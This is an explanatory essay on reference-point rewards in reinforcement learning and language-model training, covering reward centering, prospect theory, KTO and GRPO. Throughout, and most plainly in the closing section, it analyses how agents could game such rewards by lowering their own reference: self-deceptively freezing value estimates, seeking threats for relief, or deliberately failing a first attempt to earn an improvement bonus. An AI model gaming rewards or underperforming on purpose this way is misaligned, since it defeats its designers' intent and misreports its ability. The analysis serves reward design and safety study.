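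Designers accept this because it can make learning easier. In a prediction task with seven states, *Reward Centering* found that subtracting a running average made errors in the value estimates fall much faster, although they ended slightly higher because the average kept moving. The paper also tested a more refined version, which updates the average from prediction errors, on a queue where the agent accepts or rejects jobs. At γ = 0.999, ordinary value estimates reached about 1,434, while the centred ones stayed around 0.5, so the learner mainly had to estimate the differences between actions.

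### Conditions for the result to hold

The term −1.82b₀ is harmless only if the agent cannot influence b₀. Suppose the designer lets the average settle for three steps before scoring begins. An agent that sounds the alarm during those steps lowers the reference from 0 to −0.875. If it then stays quiet, it gets 0.875 × 1.82 = 1.59, while an agent that was quiet all along gets 0. The designer can prevent this by fixing the starting value or by scoring every step that enters the average. Restarts can also be exploited if they set the average back to 0, because an agent whose average has reached 1 then gains 1.82 by restarting.

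The task also has to last long enough for the reference to adjust. Each reward counts in full when it arrives, but it raises the reference on later steps, which gradually cancels most of its value. If the episode ends first, the remainder is never subtracted. Without discounting and with α = 0.5, a reward on the last step counts in full, and its value halves for each step earlier it arrives. In an episode of ten steps, one point on the last step is worth 1, while a point on each of the first five steps is worth 0.06 in total. The agent would therefore choose one point at the end over five early points, much like the people who prefer a rising series of payments to a larger total.

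With discounting, the designer can correct this by subtracting 1.82 times the final reference when the episode ends. The agent would lose the same amount if the episode continued forever with a reward of 0. *Reward Centering* describes an even simpler failure in tasks that end. If an agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, its average reward is −1, so every centred reward is 0 and the agent has no incentive to reach the goal quickly.

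An agent that cannot observe the reference may learn the wrong values even though the ranking of policies is still correct. Suppose room A has a level reward of 0 and room B has 0.2. The agent usually enters A just after a noisy step, when the reference is −0.5, and usually enters B after a long silence, when the reference is 0. Its typical reward is then 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. If it keeps one value estimate per room, it will choose A at a fork between them. People and starlings made a similar mistake when experimenters offered them familiar options in new combinations. Including the current reference in the agent's observations solves the problem by letting the agent learn that A seemed better only because of what came before it.

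### When gains and losses have different weights

The derivation relies on a drop in reward being penalized as much as an equal rise is rewarded. Suppose the designer multiplies gains by g and losses by l, and uses the previous reward as the reference. An agent whose level reward is 1 on every step then receives 0 per step. An agent whose level reward alternates between 1 and 0 receives g and −l in turn, an average of (g − l)/2. If g is larger than l, the agent earns more by alternating, even though this halves its average level reward. With g = 2 and l = 1, alternating earns 0.5 per step.

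Discounting gives the designer a small margin because each drop comes before the gain that makes up for it. A slow average gives a larger margin because it has moved less by the time the alarm stops. For γ = 0.9, the table shows how much more heavily gains must be weighted than losses before an agent in a quiet room benefits from sounding the alarm for one step.

| α | Factor on level return | Factor on starting reference | Ratio g/l above which the alarm pays |
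|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 1 | 10 | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 5.26 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 1 (previous reward) | 0.10 | 1 | 1.11 |

Most of this margin disappears when the agent looks further ahead. At γ = 0.99, the threshold for α = 0.1 falls from 2.11 to 1.10.

Weighting losses more heavily than gains causes the opposite mistake. Let g = 1 and l = 2, again with the previous reward as the reference. Suppose an agent that normally gets 0 is offered a reward of 1 for a single step. It gains 1 when the reward arrives and loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 when the reward ends, for a total of −0.8, so it refuses, even though accepting would not have lowered its level reward. With equal weights the total is +0.1, and the agent accepts.

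With a fixed reference, weighting gains and losses unequally cannot make the agent contrast-seeking, but it can still change the best policy. If the reference is 0 and losses count double, a reward level that alternates between 1 and −0.6 is worth (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1 per step. The agent would prefer a steady 0, even though the alternating rewards average +0.2.

### Prospect theory

Unequal weights for gains and losses come from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. In its usual form, the value of an outcome z relative to a reference point z₀ is

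- (z − z₀)^a for a gain,
- −λ(z₀ − z)^a for a loss.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites median values of λ = 2.25 and a = 0.88 from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains, which is known as loss aversion. An exponent a below 1 makes each additional dollar matter a little less.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning $100 and a 20 percent chance of losing $100. The gamble is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less. With the median values, its subjective value is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 2.25 × 57.5 ≈ 20, about the same as that of a guaranteed $30. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

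An agent with the median person's loss aversion would have little reason to seek relief. With the previous reward as its reference, it loses 2.25 from one noisy step and regains only 0.9 from the silence afterwards. But if the designer copies the exponent without the loss aversion, the exponent alone can create an incentive to let the reward fall quickly and recover slowly. Suppose the level reward can fall from 2 to 0 in one step and climb back one point at a time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 2^0.88 = 1.84 in the fall and gains 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97 in the climb. With λ = 2.25, it loses 4.14 in the fall, so it no longer has this incentive.

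Researchers still dispute how loss-averse people are. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that estimates the size of the effect and a later one titled "Loss aversion is not robust". The paper examines how loss-averse behaviour can come from ordinary reward maximisation when some states are catastrophic. For instance, an animal with one day's food left has more to lose from a missed meal than to gain from an extra one. An agent may therefore look loss-averse even though its reward contains no comparison.

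### Gains and losses in language-model training

Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted prospect theory to train language models on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. In their method, KTO, the "outcome" of an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the average of this quantity over the trained model's own answers. The value of an answer depends on the gap:

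- λ_D × σ(β(outcome − z₀)) for a desirable answer,
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − outcome)) for an undesirable one.

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it levels off. With β = 0.1, a desirable answer with an outcome of 10 has a value of 0.73 if z₀ is 0, but only 0.5 if z₀ is also 10. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes good answers and cannot just move away from the original model in every respect.

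KTO blocks the easiest way to move the reference. The training algorithm treats z₀ as a constant when it computes each update to the model, so the model is not rewarded for lowering it. The answers and their labels also come from a fixed dataset, so the model cannot produce bad answers now to make later ones look better.

On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for the same model trained with DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the method and tested the results on GSM8K and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

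| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| The gap itself in place of the S-shaped curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Desirable answers weighted 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable answers weighted 2 | 43 | 45.3 |

These figures come from one model and one dataset, but they suggest that the shape of the curve mattered more than the reference point. They also don't support copying human loss aversion. The default weights for desirable and undesirable answers are equal. After correcting for the number of examples of each kind, the researchers recommend weighting desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as undesirable ones. They suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

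*MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the idea to safety in continuous control. Liu and colleagues added the distorted probabilities that KTO had left out. On instruction-following, models trained on their own fresh answers had beaten a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on a fixed dataset. The modified methods closed this gap using the fixed dataset, as long as its answers were already fairly likely under the original model.

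#### Comparing answers within a group

Many language models now learn by GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that an answer gets credit for beating the group's average even if it is wrong. One might worry that the model would learn to write some bad answers to make the others look better.

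The model has no such incentive when it learns from answers it has just generated. The training algorithm changes each answer's probability p in proportion to (reward − b) × the slope of log p, where b is the baseline. Averaged over all possible answers, the b term is b × Σ p × (slope of log p) = b × (slope of Σp), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore reduces the noise in training without changing what the model learns on average.

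The baseline does affect the result when a model trains on older answers or on answers from another model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such training improves the model if the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. A lower baseline puts more emphasis on the successes. It also adds the same amount to the weight of every answer, which makes the model imitate whichever model produced the answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this imitation as a form of pessimism because it keeps the model close to what the data cover.

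Designers can also deliberately weight successes and failures unequally. Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The successes total +1.5 and the failures −1.5. Doubling the weight of each failure changes the failures' total to −3. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, tested such imbalances on programming problems with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Extra weight on successes made the models' answers less varied, because correct solutions resemble each other. Extra weight on failures produced fast early progress that later faded, as the changes to the model became concentrated in a single direction.

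Their own method starts with balanced weights and emphasises failures once the answers have lost a certain amount of variety. With the smaller model, it reached its best accuracy 20,000 training steps sooner than the best fixed weighting. The problems imbalance causes here are with learning and variety, not contrast-seeking. By contrast, an agent scored at each stage of a long task against its own earlier stages could make an early stage worse to make later ones look better.

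Comparing answers within a group gives no signal when all of them are equally good or equally bad. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for instructions with several constraints, where the reward is the share of constraints an answer satisfies. It adds a second comparison with a fixed reference of 0.5. If every answer in a group satisfies one of four constraints, the group comparison gives 0 but the fixed one gives 2 × √4 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −1. Following prospect theory, the method also weights shortfalls more heavily than gains, and it caps both. The full method satisfied all constraints up to 5 percent more often than standard GRPO, but it also varied how randomly the model sampled its answers, so the improvement cannot be attributed to loss aversion alone.

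### Fixed aspiration levels

The reference of 0.5 is a fixed aspiration level, like the one in the three-part reward that Dubey and colleagues gave their simulated agents. For each environment, they searched for the best aspiration level and the best weights for the three parts. They then judged each agent only by how much of the task's own reward it collected.

In the simplest environment, the agent had to find food in a 7 × 7 grid with walls and sinkholes that were hard to leave. It earned 1 point for every step at the food and lost 1 for stepping on poison. An agent whose reward came only from the comparison with its aspiration level collected an average of 2,097 points over 2,500 steps, compared with 1,322 for an agent with the ordinary reward. Other environments moved the agent after each meal, moved the food, or replaced the grid with a repeated choice between ten options that gave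 random rewards.

| Environment | Ordinary reward | Aspiration only | Best fixed aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 2,097 | 0.9 |
| Grid, agent moved away after each meal | 383 | 772 | 0.05 |
| Grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 0.9 |
| Ten options, clearly different | 4,384 | 4,649 | 3.5 |
| Ten options, almost identical | 4,792 | 4,786 | 3.5 |
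| Ten options, values always drifting | 32,220 | 30,880 | 5 |

Subtracting a fixed, positive aspiration level from every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless task, but it encourages exploration. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives −0.9, so the agent's estimates for the squares it has visited fall below 0, and it tries new ones until it finds the food, which gives +0.1. With the ordinary reward, the agent gets 0 on every empty square and has no reason to prefer a new one.

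The low estimates also help when the food moves. At γ = 0.99, the value of staying at the food settles at 100 with the ordinary reward, but at 5 with an aspiration of 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step without food lowers either estimate by 0.1, but the estimate of 5 needs to fall much less before an untried action looks better.

The advantage depends on setting the aspiration level well. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets +0.1 on every empty square and will probably never look for the food. An aspiration that is too high can make the agent avoid the food even after finding it. This happened in a larger, 13 × 13 grid with an aspiration of only 0.001. The agent returned to the start after each meal, and it visited the start so often that the square's estimated value became very low. Since eating led back to the start, the agent began to put off eating, taking three steps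 to reach the food from the next square instead of one. The best policy was still to eat as often as possible, but the agent failed to learn it because its estimates for familiar squares had taken in more of the negative rewards than its estimates for unfamiliar ones.

With ten almost identical options, the aspiration level didn't help the agent choose better, and the difference of 6 points in the table is far smaller than the variation between runs. But the agent's own reward was much lower. The options' average rewards were between 0.87 and 1, so an aspiration of 3.5 turned every choice into a loss of about 2.5. Dubey and colleagues compare this with the dissatisfaction people may feel when they have too many similar choices.

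A designer who only wants better exploration may do better with a method built for it. In the task with ten clearly different options, a standard exploration rule that favours uncertain options scored 4,876, more than any agent with an aspiration level. The comparison in the table also somewhat favours the agents with aspirations, because the researchers tuned the aspiration level to each environment. The best levels ranged from 0.001 to 5, so a designer who doesn't know the environment in advance could easily pick a harmful level.

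Changing the aspiration level during training sometimes helped. In a simpler version of the large grid, lowering the aspiration by 10 percent halfway through raised the score from 132 to 145. When the options' values kept drifting, an agent whose aspiration rose on every step scored 34,609, better than with the ordinary reward, although the agent's own reward kept falling. In both cases the designer set the schedule. If the agent could set the schedule, it could gain a point of reward on every later step by lowering its aspiration by one point, without finding any more food.

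## Comparing reward with the agent's own predictions

A running average gives the agent the same reference point in every situation, whereas a value estimate gives it a separate one for each state. Silence can therefore be better than expected after the warning lamp but neutral in a quiet room. Most reinforcement learning systems already compare outcomes with value estimates, and use the resulting prediction error δ to correct those estimates and adjust the agent's behaviour. This use of δ gives the agent no reason to keep its expectations low. But if a designer makes δ the reward itself, the agent can earn more by lowering its predictions.

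### Prediction error as a learning signal

Many agents learn by *policy gradient*, the rule that GRPO applies to whole answers. After each action, the training algorithm changes the agent's parameters in proportion to

(return − b(s)) × slope of log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a in state s, and the slope measures how log p(a) changes with the parameters. The baseline b(s) is usually the value estimate for s instead of a group average, but it cancels on average for the same reason. Averaged over the actions in a state, it contributes b(s) × slope of Σp(a), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. This holds within each state, so the baseline can differ between states.

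Suppose the alarm is sounding, and the agent is equally likely to press the switch immediately, for a return of −1, or to wait one step and then press, for a return of −1.9. If the probability of pressing is a logistic function of a single parameter, the slope of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to that parameter is +0.5 for a press and −0.5 for a wait.

| Baseline | Change after a press | Change after a wait | Average change |
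|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.95 | +0.225 |
| −1.45 (the average return) | +0.225 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| −10 | +4.5 | −4.05 | +0.225 |

The agent learns to press at the same average rate with all three baselines. The baseline of −10 is far too low, so both returns exceed it, by 9 and 8.1 points, but this only makes learning noisier.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof for language models. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The baseline may depend on the state but not on the next token.

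The full prediction error also contains γV̂(s′), which does depend on the action, and mistakes in this term can mislead the learner. If the agent wrongly estimates −3 for quiet and −1 for a sounding alarm, pressing the switch produces an error of −2.7 and waiting only −0.9, so the agent learns to wait. A common remedy is to add the prediction errors from later steps. As Gershman explains, the full discounted sum of errors avoids this bias but can be very noisy, so designers often give later errors less weight.

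### Scoring answers against each other

Estimating values for a large language model usually takes a second large network. GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without one because its baseline is the group's average reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves the memory that the second network would need. Each answer's score, its *advantage*, is

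(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, so the baseline depends slightly on the action. Compared with using the mean of the other answers, this only multiplies the advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, and a larger learning rate makes up for it. For example, if one answer out of four is correct, its reward is 0.75 above the group mean and 1 above the mean of the other three.

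Dividing by the standard deviation has a bigger effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work it out exactly for answers that earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The update for a question moves the model towards its correct answers and away from its wrong ones. The size of this movement is proportional to the group's standard deviation with the division, and to the square of the standard deviation without it. For groups of eight, this gives:

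| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Update size with division | Update size without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group changes the model 2.3 times as much as a group with one correct answer without the division, but only 1.5 times as much with it. The division therefore shifts weight towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. They also criticise GRPO for dividing each answer's contribution by its length, because a long wrong answer is then penalised less per token than a short one. Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. In their experiments, it stopped answers from growing ever longer and made wrong answers substantially shorter.

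It is less clear that the difficulty bias does harm. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with large groups GRPO maximises the arcsine of √p, where p is the chance of a correct answer, instead of p itself. Both rise together, so the best policy for a single question is the same. The choice matters when questions compete for the model's limited capacity, because a small gain in p counts 2.3 times as much on a question the model solves 5 or 95 percent of the time as on one it solves half of the time. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions in groups of eight. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each question had its own parameter, so the simulation did not include competition between questions.

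Designers who use penalties have more reason to worry, because the division can hide how large a penalty is. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) notes that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. If seven answers earn 0 and the eighth is penalized, the eighth's advantage is −2.65 whether its reward is −1 or −1,000. Raising the penalty to mark a catastrophic mistake therefore has no effect in such a group. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a system to plan safe trajectories, warns that this rescaling can distort training when the sizes of the rewards express priorities.

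The division can also magnify trivial rewards. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four of them earn 0.01 for being short. Their advantages are +1 and the others' are −1, the same as if four answers had been correct. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem and uses plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible to avoid it.

Some training systems sample a group of answers to each question and discard groups that are all correct or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the remaining groups are a biased sample. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model solves a question 90 percent of the time. A correct answer is then 0.1 above the model's average reward. In the remaining groups of eight, it is about 0.17 above the group mean on average, because the all-correct groups have been discarded.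 Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

These distortions all affect which lessons the model learns most strongly, but as long as each answer's reward depends only on that answer, none of them lets an answer gain by making the others worse.

### When answers affect each other's rewards

That condition fails for a growing number of rewards. For example, a designer may keep a model's answers varied by rewarding each answer for differing from the rest of its group. The baseline then contains rewards that the answer has influenced, so the proof no longer applies.

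In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate what GRPO maximises when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. They leave out the division by the standard deviation. In a group of K answers, the expected update gives an answer's own reward a weight of 1 and its effect on the others' total reward a weight of −1/(K − 1). Suppose an answer in a group of eight lowers the reward of each of the other seven by 0.1 and leaves its own unchanged. The group's total reward falls by 0.7, but the answer gains 0.7/7 = 0.1 in the comparison because it has lowered its own reference.

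With groups of two, a bonus for variety cancels out. If two different answers each earn a bonus of 1, the mean reward also rises by 1, so both advantages stay the same. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters learned to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. Before training, the squared error between the model's proportions and the real ones was 0.20. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, because the model settled on the majority answer. With groups of four or eight, the error fell only to 0.18.

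Gao, Shi and colleagues correct the problem by crediting each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, which reduced the error to 0.08 with groups of two. On open-ended requests, the corrected method produced 4.56 distinct answers out of ten, against 2.65 for GRPO and 4.33 for the untrained model. GRPO's first answer scored higher on quality, at 9.04 against 8.51, as expected if the variety bonus had cancelled, leaving only quality. These experiments show models neglecting variety but not writing answers to spoil others, although the formula would reward them for this.

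The advantage is a poor measure of success because it can rise when the answers are no better. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers a group in which every answer is correct, so every advantage is 0, and adds artificial answers with a reward of 0. With eight correct answers, adding one artificial failure raises each correct answer's advantage to 0.33, adding eight raises it to 0.97, and adding 64 raises it to 2.81. Maximizing the advantage alone would therefore mean adding failures without limit.

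### Prediction error as happiness

Daswani and Leike ask what would follow if δ measured an agent's happiness. The two parts of δ, payout and good news, can each come from luck or pessimism. Luck is the gap between what happened and what the agent should have expected, and pessimism is the gap between what the agent should have expected and what it did expect.

The agent that wrongly expects the alarm after every warning lamp has an estimate of −0.9 instead of −0.45. Its prediction errors divide as follows.

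| After the lamp | Prediction error | From luck | From pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm stays quiet | +0.9 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| The alarm sounds | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 |

Good and bad luck cancel over time, but the agent gains 0.45 from pessimism whatever happens. If it learns the true odds, this gain disappears. The general proof takes one line. The true value V(s) is by definition the average of r + γV(s′) under the agent's policy, so for an agent that knows the true values,

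average δ = average of [r + γV(s′)] − V(s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

The average can even be negative if an agent knows the values of the best policy but does not follow it. In the alarm room, these values are 0 for quiet and −1 for a sounding alarm. If the agent occasionally presses the switch in a quiet room to explore, each press produces an error of 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9, and no later positive error offsets it.

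Daswani and Leike compared their definition of happiness with data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between gambles and sure amounts and rated their happiness as they played. The predicted happiness correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model based on rewards alone. The game could not clearly distinguish the definition from the rewards-only model, because its expected reward was close to 0, so a good reward was nearly always also better than expected.

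An agent whose estimates cannot improve is a different matter. Suppose the room stays quiet forever, so that every reward is 0, but the estimate for every state is frozen at −10. Then

δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = +1

on every step. The agent expects an endless alarm, and each step of silence surprises it again. If the estimate is −11, the error is +1.1 in silence and still +0.1 while the alarm sounds. In general, Daswani and Leike note, δ is positive on every step if the estimates are frozen below the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is −10 here. They add that such an agent would not act sensibly. If it chooses actions by its estimates, and these are the same everywhere, it has no basis for choosing.

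Pessimism can also prevent pleasant surprises, because it affects the agent's behaviour as well as its reference point. In one example, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or lose 1 point to reach a place that gives 2 points on every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never makes the trip, so its prediction error stays at 0. A slightly optimistic one gets an error of about −1 on the way and about +2 on arrival, followed by a long series of smaller positive errors as its estimate catches up.

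### Expected prediction error as an objective

Daswani and Leike argue that an agent that tried to maximise its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner. Gershman proposes almost exactly this objective for an agent that chooses its own goals. Each possible goal is a state that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in it. An agent that chose goals by their value would keep picking the nearest reachable one. Gershman's agent instead compares goals by their *expected prediction error*, the average discounted sum of the errors that would follow.

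If the estimates stay frozen, each error in this sum adds γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) to the reward, which is the discounted difference from potential-based shaping with V̂ as the potential. The later estimates cancel, so the average total is V − V̂ at the starting point. Once the agent has chosen a goal, V̂ at that point is a constant, so the same policy maximises both prediction error and ordinary value. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) relies on a similar fact. Its learning rule explicitly maximises the error of a reward prediction, which is equivalent to maximising the reward while the prediction is fixed.

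Between goals, V̂ is not a constant, and the agent prefers goals whose value it underestimates. Since a perfectly learned goal scores 0 however valuable it is, Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error:

αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

The weight α runs from 0 (only surprise counts) to 1 (only value counts). Some invented goals show the effect, with α = 0.25 in the last two columns:

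| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected error | Mixture | Mixture once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Underestimated | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Overestimated | 5 | 9 | −4 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent first pursues the underestimated goal, learns its value, and then returns to the familiar one, which is the exploration Gershman wants. The overestimated goal is more of a problem, because an agent that could foresee the disappointment would not try the goal and so would not correct its estimate. Gershman compares this to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

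### Who controls the prediction

Gershman says this objective is "hard to game by self-deception" for two reasons. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon learn to expect the reward, and its prediction error would fall to 0. An agent that slowed its own learning would get larger errors but lose value.

The first reason holds when only surprise counts, but the mixture also includes a share α of the value. If the agent makes its present state the goal and can stay there, it earns 1 on every step, for a total value of 10. With α = 0.25, the mixture is 2.5 even after the agent has learned to expect this reward, which is higher than for any learned goal in the table. Adding the value term therefore brings back some of the preference for easy goals that the prediction error was meant to remove.

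Whether the second reason holds depends on how much value the agent loses. Suppose an agent in a quiet room has accurate estimates, so that V, V̂ and the mixture are all 0. Suppose it can then freeze all its estimates at −10, and that it presses the switch at random afterwards because its estimates no longer guide it. The alarm sounds on half of all later steps, which lowers V to −4.5. The mixture is now −4.5 + 10 × (1 − α). With α = 0.25 this is +3, and self-deception raises the mixture for any α below 0.55. If the agent keeps a second, accurate set of estimates for choosing its actions, it loses no value, and self-deception raises the mixture for any α below 1. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and so in how prone they are to deceiving themselves.

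An agent that cannot edit its estimates is in a much weaker position. Suppose the designer fixes a learning rule that changes the estimate for a state by η times each prediction error there. Over any period, the errors in that state add up to the change in its estimate divided by η, so they add up to 0 if the estimate ends where it began. An agent whose estimates are accurate, and as high as they can be while remaining accurate, must lower them through negative errors before it can gain from raising them again. With discounting, the earlier losses outweigh the later gains, as they do for an agent with a running average.

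This protection rests on three conditions:

- The agent must not be able to set or reset its estimates. In a quiet room, an agent that starts with V̂ = −10 collects a discounted total of 10/(1 + 0.9η). That is 10 if it never learns, 9.2 with η = 0.1, and still 5.3 with η = 1, the fastest possible learning. Fast learning only limits how much the agent gains from each reset.
- The learning rule must apply to every error that the agent receives as reward. If the estimates ignore what happens during an alarm, for instance, the agent's errors no longer have to add up to 0.
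- The rule must treat good and bad surprises alike. Suppose estimates fall twice as fast after bad surprises as they rise after good ones. Faced with an even chance of losing 1 point or nothing, the agent's estimate settles around −0.67 instead of −0.5. The errors are then −0.33 and +0.67, an average of +0.17. A reliable silence gives an average error of 0, so in the long run the agent earns more from the gamble, even though it loses half a point of level reward each time.

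### Rewarding only pleasant surprises

A designer might want to reward pleasant surprises without punishing unpleasant ones, perhaps to encourage exploration or to spare the agent disappointment. Doing so gives the agent an incentive to seek out threats, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

Suppose each round starts in a quiet room, where the agent can light the warning lamp or leave it off. If the agent lights the lamp, there is an even chance that it receives a penalty of 1 or that the environment cancels the penalty. The round then ends. Ignoring discounting, the lamp's value is −0.5, and an agent that has so far left the lamp off estimates the quiet room's value as 0. The table shows what this agent receives for lighting the lamp under four kinds of reward.

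| Reward | Lighting the lamp | If the penalty comes | If it is called off | Average for the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Full prediction error | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Positive errors only | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

With the full prediction error, the drop in predicted reward when the lamp is lit counts against the agent, and the total matches the ordinary reward. If only positive errors count, neither lighting the lamp nor the penalty lowers the agent's reward, and the relief adds 0.5 half of the time. The agent therefore averages 0.25 per round for a choice that lowers its ordinary reward by half a point on average.

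More experience doesn't solve this problem. An agent stops benefiting from pessimism once its estimates are accurate, but here the estimates are already accurate, and the agent gains from uncertainty that learning can't remove. If a penalty of size c follows with probability q, the average relief is c × q × (1 − q). It is largest when q is one half, and it doubles when the penalty doubles. An agent that can choose its threats will therefore prefer serious ones with uncertain outcomes. It gains nothing from a penalty that it always cancels itself, because it soon learns not to expect the penalty.

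Keeping the ordinary penalty helps only if the bonus for positive errors is small. If the bonus has weight w and the threat comes true half the time, lighting the lamp yields −0.5 + 0.25w, which is positive when w exceeds 2. If the threat comes true only one time in ten, lighting the lamp yields −0.1 + 0.09w, which is positive when w exceeds about 1.11. A designer who tests the reward only at even odds could still miss that it encourages rare threats.

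Rewarding the size of the error regardless of its sign makes the lamp even more attractive, and some exploration methods do this deliberately. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) trains one policy to explore and another to earn the task's reward. The explorer's reward is the absolute prediction error of the other policy's network. The explorer therefore doesn't directly control the reference, and it also observes the network's parameters, so it can learn which surprises no longer earn reward. But as Gershman points out, agents that pursue unpleasant surprises as well as pleasant ones may spend a lot of time in bad states. The information gained may justify this in a simulation, but on a real machine the designer would need to limit what the explorer can try.

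An agent can also become risk-seeking because its learning rule overweights good outcomes. Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, simulated agents on small grids with three ways of calculating δ. Some agents weighted outcomes by their true probabilities, some assumed that they controlled their own actions, and some assumed that they controlled the results as well. Only the last group gambled persistently. They did so because they overestimated their chances, so more accurate predictions would have stopped them. An agent that receives reward only for positive errors lights the lamp even when it predicts the odds accurately, so the designer has to change its reward.

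## Rewarding improvement on the agent's earlier attempt

If an agent is rewarded for how much its second attempt at a task improves on its first, it can lower the reference point at once by doing badly the first time. This is much easier than lowering its own predictions, which an agent with a fixed learning rule can do only by getting outcomes worse than it predicted.

### When it pays to fail first

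Suppose a language model answers a question twice and earns 1 point for each right answer, so that r₁ and r₂ are each 0 or 1. The designer wants the model to learn to correct itself and adds a bonus of a(r₂ − r₁) for improvement. The total is

r₁ + r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − a)r₁ + (1 + a)r₂

A right first answer therefore adds 1 − a to the total, which is negative once a exceeds 1.

| First answer | Second answer | Level reward | Total with a = 0.5 | Total with a = 10 |
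|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −9 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The model earns the most reward by being right both times with the small bonus, but by failing first with the large one. Failing first is contrast-seeking because the model gives up a point of level reward to widen the gap between its attempts. If the second attempt's reward is discounted by 0.9, the bonus size above which failing first earns more rises from 1 to 1.11, the same as for the bonus in the alarm room.

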